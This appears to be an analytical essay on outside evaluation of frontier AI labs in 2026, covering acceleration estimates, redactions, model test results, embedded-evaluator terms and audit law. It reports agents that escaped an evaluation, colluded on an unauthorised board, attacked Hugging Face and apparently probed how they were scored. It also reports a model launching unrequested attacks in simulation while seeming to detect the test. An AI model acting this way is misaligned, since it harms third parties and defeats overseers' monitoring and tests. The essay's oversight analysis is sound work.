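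Better methods come from researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of each. With the same computers, a lab would need nine times the research work to triple its output. Her range of 2 to 3 times the output therefore requires 4 to 9 times the work. She raises this to about 10 because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

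Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls. Users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. The match with Cotra's estimate doesn't strongly support either number, because her result depends heavily on the equal weights. If methods had to improve 2.5 times as fast, the required speed-up would be about 6 times with a 50% weight on researchers' work, less than 4 times with 70%, and about 21 times with 30%.

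In a July note, METR (2026) had calculated a much lower figure from the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI lets them produce eight times as much code, they are 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive under a standard economic model. This calculation assumes AI helps only with coding, so the estimate is too low if AI also helps with other work. It could also be too high, because AI may write longer code than a person would for the same job.

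| What someone measured | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in test scores, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | METR, November |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | METR's guess, November |
| Speed of research, compared with research without AI | Less than 2 times | Anthropic, August |
| Researchers' speed-up implied by doubled progress | About 10 times | Cotra, November |
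| Researchers' speed-up implied by their code | About 2.8 times | METR, July |
| Share of research work that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic, August |

### The missing evidence and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the public version, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

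The redactions make some findings harder to check than others. The estimate from test scores and its range are public. But Cotra notes that METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause are missing, so outsiders mostly have to take the 80% figure on trust. Seeing the unredacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen it were unsure how to interpret it.

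Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

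The argument about a roadmap makes sense for details of training methods. But it serves Anthropic's commercial interests more than most safety arguments do, because the same secrecy protects its lead over competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that the information was also commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't tell how many redactions Anthropic would have made for safety alone.

### Claude Mythos Preview

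METR, AISI and Anthropic all tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but they measured different things. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on its software tasks. AISI had the model attack a simulated network, and it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Anthropic reported that the model had completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours.

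METR's 16-hour figure and Anthropic's 40-hour figure don't conflict. METR gave its figure as a minimum because it had too few long tasks to measure a longer time horizon reliably. Even a model with a time horizon of exactly 16 hours would sometimes complete a 40-hour task. Anthropic's three tasks are also too few to show how often the model would succeed at other tasks of the same length.

The model succeeded in only 30% of AISI's attempts, which is below METR's 50% standard, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30% chance and doesn't affect the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 97%. On a real network the chance could be much lower, because a failed attempt might alert the defenders. AISI's sample was also only ten attempts, so the true success rate on its network could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

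AISI's test is the most useful for deciding how urgently to protect a company's network. METR's and Anthropic's results are more useful for judging how much work people could hand over to the model, although neither shows whether it would do that work honestly. The results don't contradict each other, as they would if, for example, METR had found that the model couldn't do long technical tasks at all.

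### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and AISI both found reason to worry about GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework and one no earlier OpenAI model had reached. That rating concerns what the model could do if misused, while AISI's results, published on 28 September, concern what it did when nobody had asked it to attack anything.

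AISI tested a pre-release version entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These percentages don't predict how often the public version would attack someone, because customers use the model with more safeguards and the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Still, the tendency to attack comes from the model, and switching off a filter only makes it easier for an attack to get through.

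The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may also combine changes in willingness and skill. Suppose two models each start an unrequested attack in 40% of runs, but the older one completes a sixth of its attacks and the newer one completes three-quarters. The results would be about 7% and 30%, even though both were equally willing to attack. The newer model would still be more dangerous, but to fix it, its developer would need to know whether willingness or skill had changed.

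AISI's findings are harder to reconcile with Sam Altman's description of Astra as OpenAI's "most aligned model ever". Both could be true if Astra behaves better in most situations and worse in the kind AISI simulated. OpenAI's average user is unlikely to notice a fault that appears only in long software projects, so a company that judges alignment mainly by everyday use could sincerely make that claim and still miss what AISI found.

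OpenAI's Critical rating is some evidence against the view that labs always play down danger. The rating led OpenAI to restrict access to the model's full cyber abilities, which presumably lost it some business. But the rating also advertised how powerful the model was, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to give a high rating too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The investigations of OpenAI's runaway agents allow a different kind of comparison, because they concern something that had already happened. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could study what had happened on its own systems, while OpenAI had the records of its agents.

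OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research all published reports on 26 August. According to Fortune, all three found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agreement is reassuring, but less so than three independent counts would be. METR lists its investigation as a partnership with a developer, and investigators who rely on the same company's records will share any gaps in them.

METR focused on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It found that agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It also concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, more than to steal the answers.

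This conclusion about motive was METR's most useful contribution. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have removed much of their reason to break out by storing the answers more securely. Agents trying to find out how they will be scored have a reason to break out of almost any test. But motive is also the hardest thing to establish from records, because an agent's written reasoning may leave out its real reasons.

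OpenAI couldn't hide the attack once Hugging Face had disclosed it, and investigators elsewhere might eventually have traced it. That probably left the three reports less room to differ. A lab that finds a serious fault in private has more freedom in how it describes the fault.

### How much do incentives explain?

Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card reports 1.7, while METR found 1.9. According to Infobae, METR says the figures differ because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express identifies three of them, whose training finished between July and October. The difference came from newer data, which METR could use only because it had access, and does not show that Anthropic preferred the lower figure.

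Anthropic's August risk report is better evidence about incentives, because the company wrote a public and a private version at about the same time. Anthropic admitted only in the private version that the speed-up might already be above two, although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely to be too high than too low.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its larger assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", Brinsa reports. METR concluded that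 the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Differences in access, method or timing can't explain why Anthropic expressed more doubt in one version than in the other. Confidentiality could explain why it left out the data, but admitting that the figure might be above two would have revealed very little to a competitor. The public wording may still have been an honest attempt to simplify a complicated estimate.

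A doubling in the rate of progress matters to Anthropic because it is a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

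METR's estimate doesn't settle which of them is right. Its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. The estimate also compares recent progress with a period when growth may have been unusually slow, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic's incentives were mixed, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may like to hear that progress is speeding up.

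METR could have been biased in the other direction, since a nonprofit that warns about loss of control gets more attention for an alarming result. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. METR also agreed with Anthropic in both May and November that the models under review posed little catastrophic risk.

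Most of the disagreement in these cases therefore comes from differences in what the evaluators measured, when they measured it and which models they could access. Incentives seem to have affected how companies described their results more than the results themselves. An outsider can detect this influence only by comparing a company's public and private statements, which METR could do here because Anthropic let it read both.

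## Can an outside evaluator be given access that a company cannot withdraw?

Anthropic chose to let METR read its private statements. How easily a company can reverse such a choice depends on what it has committed to. Breaking a promise does some damage to its reputation. A contract binds it for a fixed time, and only to the access that the contract lists. A legal duty lasts until lawmakers or a court remove it, and a company that refuses to comply can face a penalty.

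### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators embedded in the company "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether both its training methods and its finished models were safe. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom some banking regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, because the supervisor's authority comes from the law. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He adds that METR is too small for the job and too close to the labs, since by its own account some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and it shares a research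 centre with some of them. He thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants.

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court will enforce it. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure.

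The accord also leaves companies a lot of room to decide what counts as an audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's pledge as one to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". OpenAI has said that its own pilot assessments support its commitments under the accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but none of those pilots is an audit in the strict sense.

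### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

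Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR can question these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. The terms improved during the negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

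A company doesn't need a veto to limit what the public learns from an evaluation, because redactions can do the same. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, they left readers with the conclusions but without most of the best evidence for them.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.
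- Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access to similar publication rights.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. This is a cautious way to start with a new evaluator, but it also means Anthropic will read SecureBio's review before making that decision.

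Anthropic's other evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, while the nonprofits in its planned pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture has such business with Anthropic, since the two already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

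### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The terms differ a great deal.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can test saved versions of the model from that run, read records of what the model did and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities, but only within this run, and OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring.

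Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week in May, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a log that shows the gap. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

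Apollo can also speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to raise it with Apollo under these rules.

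Transluce has published the clearest account of the conditions on its access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will test at least one such model. Transluce will report its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes to that committee.

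Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Critics said this fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why there was any negotiation when Altman had already made the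 commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. That may be true for the four subjects OpenAI agreed to, but Mowshowitz notes that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first job Amodei listed for an embedded evaluator.

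The pilots are still better than nothing, and they allow more openness about their own limits than METR's risk assessment in the spring, which companies could leave without the public being told. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know if OpenAI refuses a lot, though not what Transluce would have found with the access it was denied.

### What the law can compel

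The European Union comes closest to giving outside evaluators access that a company can't withdraw. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a large-scale ("systemic") risk, or to judge whether a company complies with the Act when the company's information isn't enough. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

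A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Commission can also respond to an unfavourable finding by requiring the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, which METR cannot do.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | AI Act, Article 92 |
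|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Six METR staff | Staff whom OpenAI approves | AI Office or appointed experts |
| Who chooses them | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce | The Commission |
| Who pays | METR pays its staff; Anthropic gives free tokens | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI covers computing | Presumably the Commission |
| Who sees the findings | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions; a board committee sees everything | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
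| What follows a refusal | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Transluce can appeal to the board committee and publicise the refusal | A possible fine |

The Commission's power also has limits. It is for investigating particular concerns, so it doesn't place anyone inside a lab year-round. It applies to models on the European market, and may not cover an agent that a lab uses only for its own research in California. A company could also challenge a request in court, or comply slowly and give the least helpful answers it could defend. An engineer who wants METR to understand a system will probably explain more than one who is answering the Commission with a lawyer present.

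The EU's code of practice gives outside evaluators a more regular role, but companies choose them, and the code gives a rejected evaluator no right to access. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. A signatory that finds nobody has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

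Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect, because it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Requiring an audit doesn't give any particular auditor a right to stay, though. If a developer can choose and replace its auditor, it can legally drop a critical one, just as any company can change accountants.

Two Californian bills, described here in their 2025 form, deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have rewarded developers for accepting scrutiny, but they could still have refused. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and given the public a way to report misconduct.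 This would have made bad auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't have given good ones access to labs.

Governments can also obtain a lab's records by suing it. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that he described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can punish a refusal. But a lawsuit starts after something has gone wrong, takes years, and is meant more to prove a case than to find out how a system works.

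### What a full audit would involve

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to a financial audit. Private auditors, some of them nonprofits, would check a lab's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. They would examine the whole company, including AI it uses only internally, for risks from misuse, unintended AI behaviour, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction.

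Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly concern a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best that existing practice had achieved as of January 2026, as a minimum for all frontier AI, and they want the leading labs to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

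A lab might claim that its monitors catch nearly all attempts by its internal AI agents to get around its controls. An auditor working at AAL-1 might test the monitors in a setting the lab provides and accept the lab's account of how staff use them. An auditor aiming for AAL-2 would want to check that account. It would need the monitors and the agents themselves, the agents' activity logs, records of past alarms and how staff responded, and private interviews with the people on duty. It would also want records of the agents' computing use. If the logs accounted for only 80% of that computing, the lab would have to explain the rest.

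Suppose the auditor designs 200 attacks and the monitor misses ten. The miss rate is 5%, and the true rate for such attacks is plausibly between about 3% and 9%. The auditor then reads 3,000 agent sessions chosen at random from a million and finds no misbehaviour that the lab had missed. This would be reassuring, but it would only show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 sessions contained missed misbehaviour, which could still mean up to about 1,000 sessions in the million.

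The auditor could fairly conclude that the monitor catches most attacks of the kinds it tried, that staff respond to alarms as the lab says, and that undetected misbehaviour isn't common. It couldn't promise that the monitor would catch a cleverer agent. It also couldn't be certain that the lab had handed over every log, even if the logs matched the computing records, since the lab supplied those too. The higher levels are meant to close that gap.

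The conclusion would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues say that audit findings should state their assumptions and expire automatically when one no longer holds. If the lab replaced the monitor a month later, nobody should keep quoting the 5% figure. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois would therefore need smaller checks in between, for instance after a major release or a serious incident.

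METR's access at Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1, because its staff can examine internal systems without relying entirely on prepared answers. But nobody has a settled way to certify that an assessment has reached a given level, and a lab would have an interest in claiming a higher level.

### Too few auditors, and the danger of lenient ones

Auditing every large lab annually would take many more people than do this work now. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unread. Large banks, by comparison, get teams of resident examiners who can draw on decades of experience.

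The investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face supports his point. Three outside researchers had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AI may eventually relieve the shortage of auditors, but for now people still have to check its work.

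If Anthropic and Accenture invest as much as they expect to, the resulting $400 million a year, more than four times AISI's budget, should help. Legal demand should help too, since a consultancy will train auditors once it knows that labs in Illinois must hire them. But it may train them too quickly. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the field lacks technical standards, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare, and an inexperienced auditor with no standard to follow may do little more than complete a checklist.

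A lab with ten auditors to choose from can also pick whichever one found the fewest problems at its competitors, so the auditor may be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and a body to supervise the auditors. They model that body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies and can bar them. They also want new ways to pay auditors but don't settle on one. One option would be to assign auditors at random and pay them centrally, as in the Gujarat trial.

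Companies can shop around among nonprofits too. OpenAI chose all four of its assessors and gave each a different scope. As Mother Jones points out, a company that can do this can influence what the assessors find. It can assign the most critical organisation to the area with the least to criticise. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, and METR and Apollo are demanding evaluators, but standard terms would remove the temptation.

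### Leaks and delays

Labs worry that an evaluator with full access may reveal their secrets. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to attack their systems. Anthropic limits the risk by withholding its models' architecture even from METR.

Secrecy rules can also discourage people from telling auditors things they ought to know. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees will have noticed them. A workable rule has to protect the lab's secrets and make clear that employees won't lose their jobs for answering auditors' questions honestly. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for good-faith researchers and auditors,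 but employees would need separate protection.

Delay can affect both releases and reports. A lab won't want to hold back a model for three months while auditors finish, especially if a rival has just released one. Embedded evaluators reduce this problem because they can start during training. An annual audit of the company doesn't have to hold up a release, but it may come too late to stop a bad one.

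Labs also want time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this is one of the seven principles OpenAI set out for its assessors. The delay is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could use, but much less so for a finding that the company broke its own policy, because publishing that doesn't help an attacker. Security researchers who find an exploitable flaw often give the company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, and then publish even if the company hasn't fixed it. With an open-ended period, a lab could wait until it had replaced the model and then call the report out of date.

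### Nonprofits, officials or licensed firms

METR has never been sure that it wants to be an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that its priority was the science of evaluation, and that it could succeed at this without being an auditor. It wanted to develop methods that a government, a lab's own team or another outside body could use. An official auditor has to follow a set procedure, cover every company on schedule and defend its decisions against lawyers. If METR's 25 technical staff did that every year for six labs, they would have little time left to check whether the procedure tested for the right things.

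Licensed firms are better suited to regular audits. They can hire in large numbers, charge for their work and replace staff who leave. They also have the strongest reason to keep a client happy, so licensing only works if somebody can take away their licence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving that power to a nonprofit, with standards that the government approves.

Only a government can compel a lab to give evaluators access. It can draw on outside expertise to do the evaluation, as the European AI Office already takes advice from METR and SecureBio. Under Article 92, the Commission could appoint outside specialists to evaluate a model, which would give them a right of access that doesn't depend on the lab's consent. But they would depend on the Commission to appoint them, and it could be reluctant for political reasons, such as a trade dispute with the United States.

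The US centre's access depends entirely on voluntary agreements. To make that access equally secure, Congress would have to write the centre into law, give it the right to demand a model, and set a penalty for companies that refuse. The labs that now support the centre might be less supportive if it had these powers.
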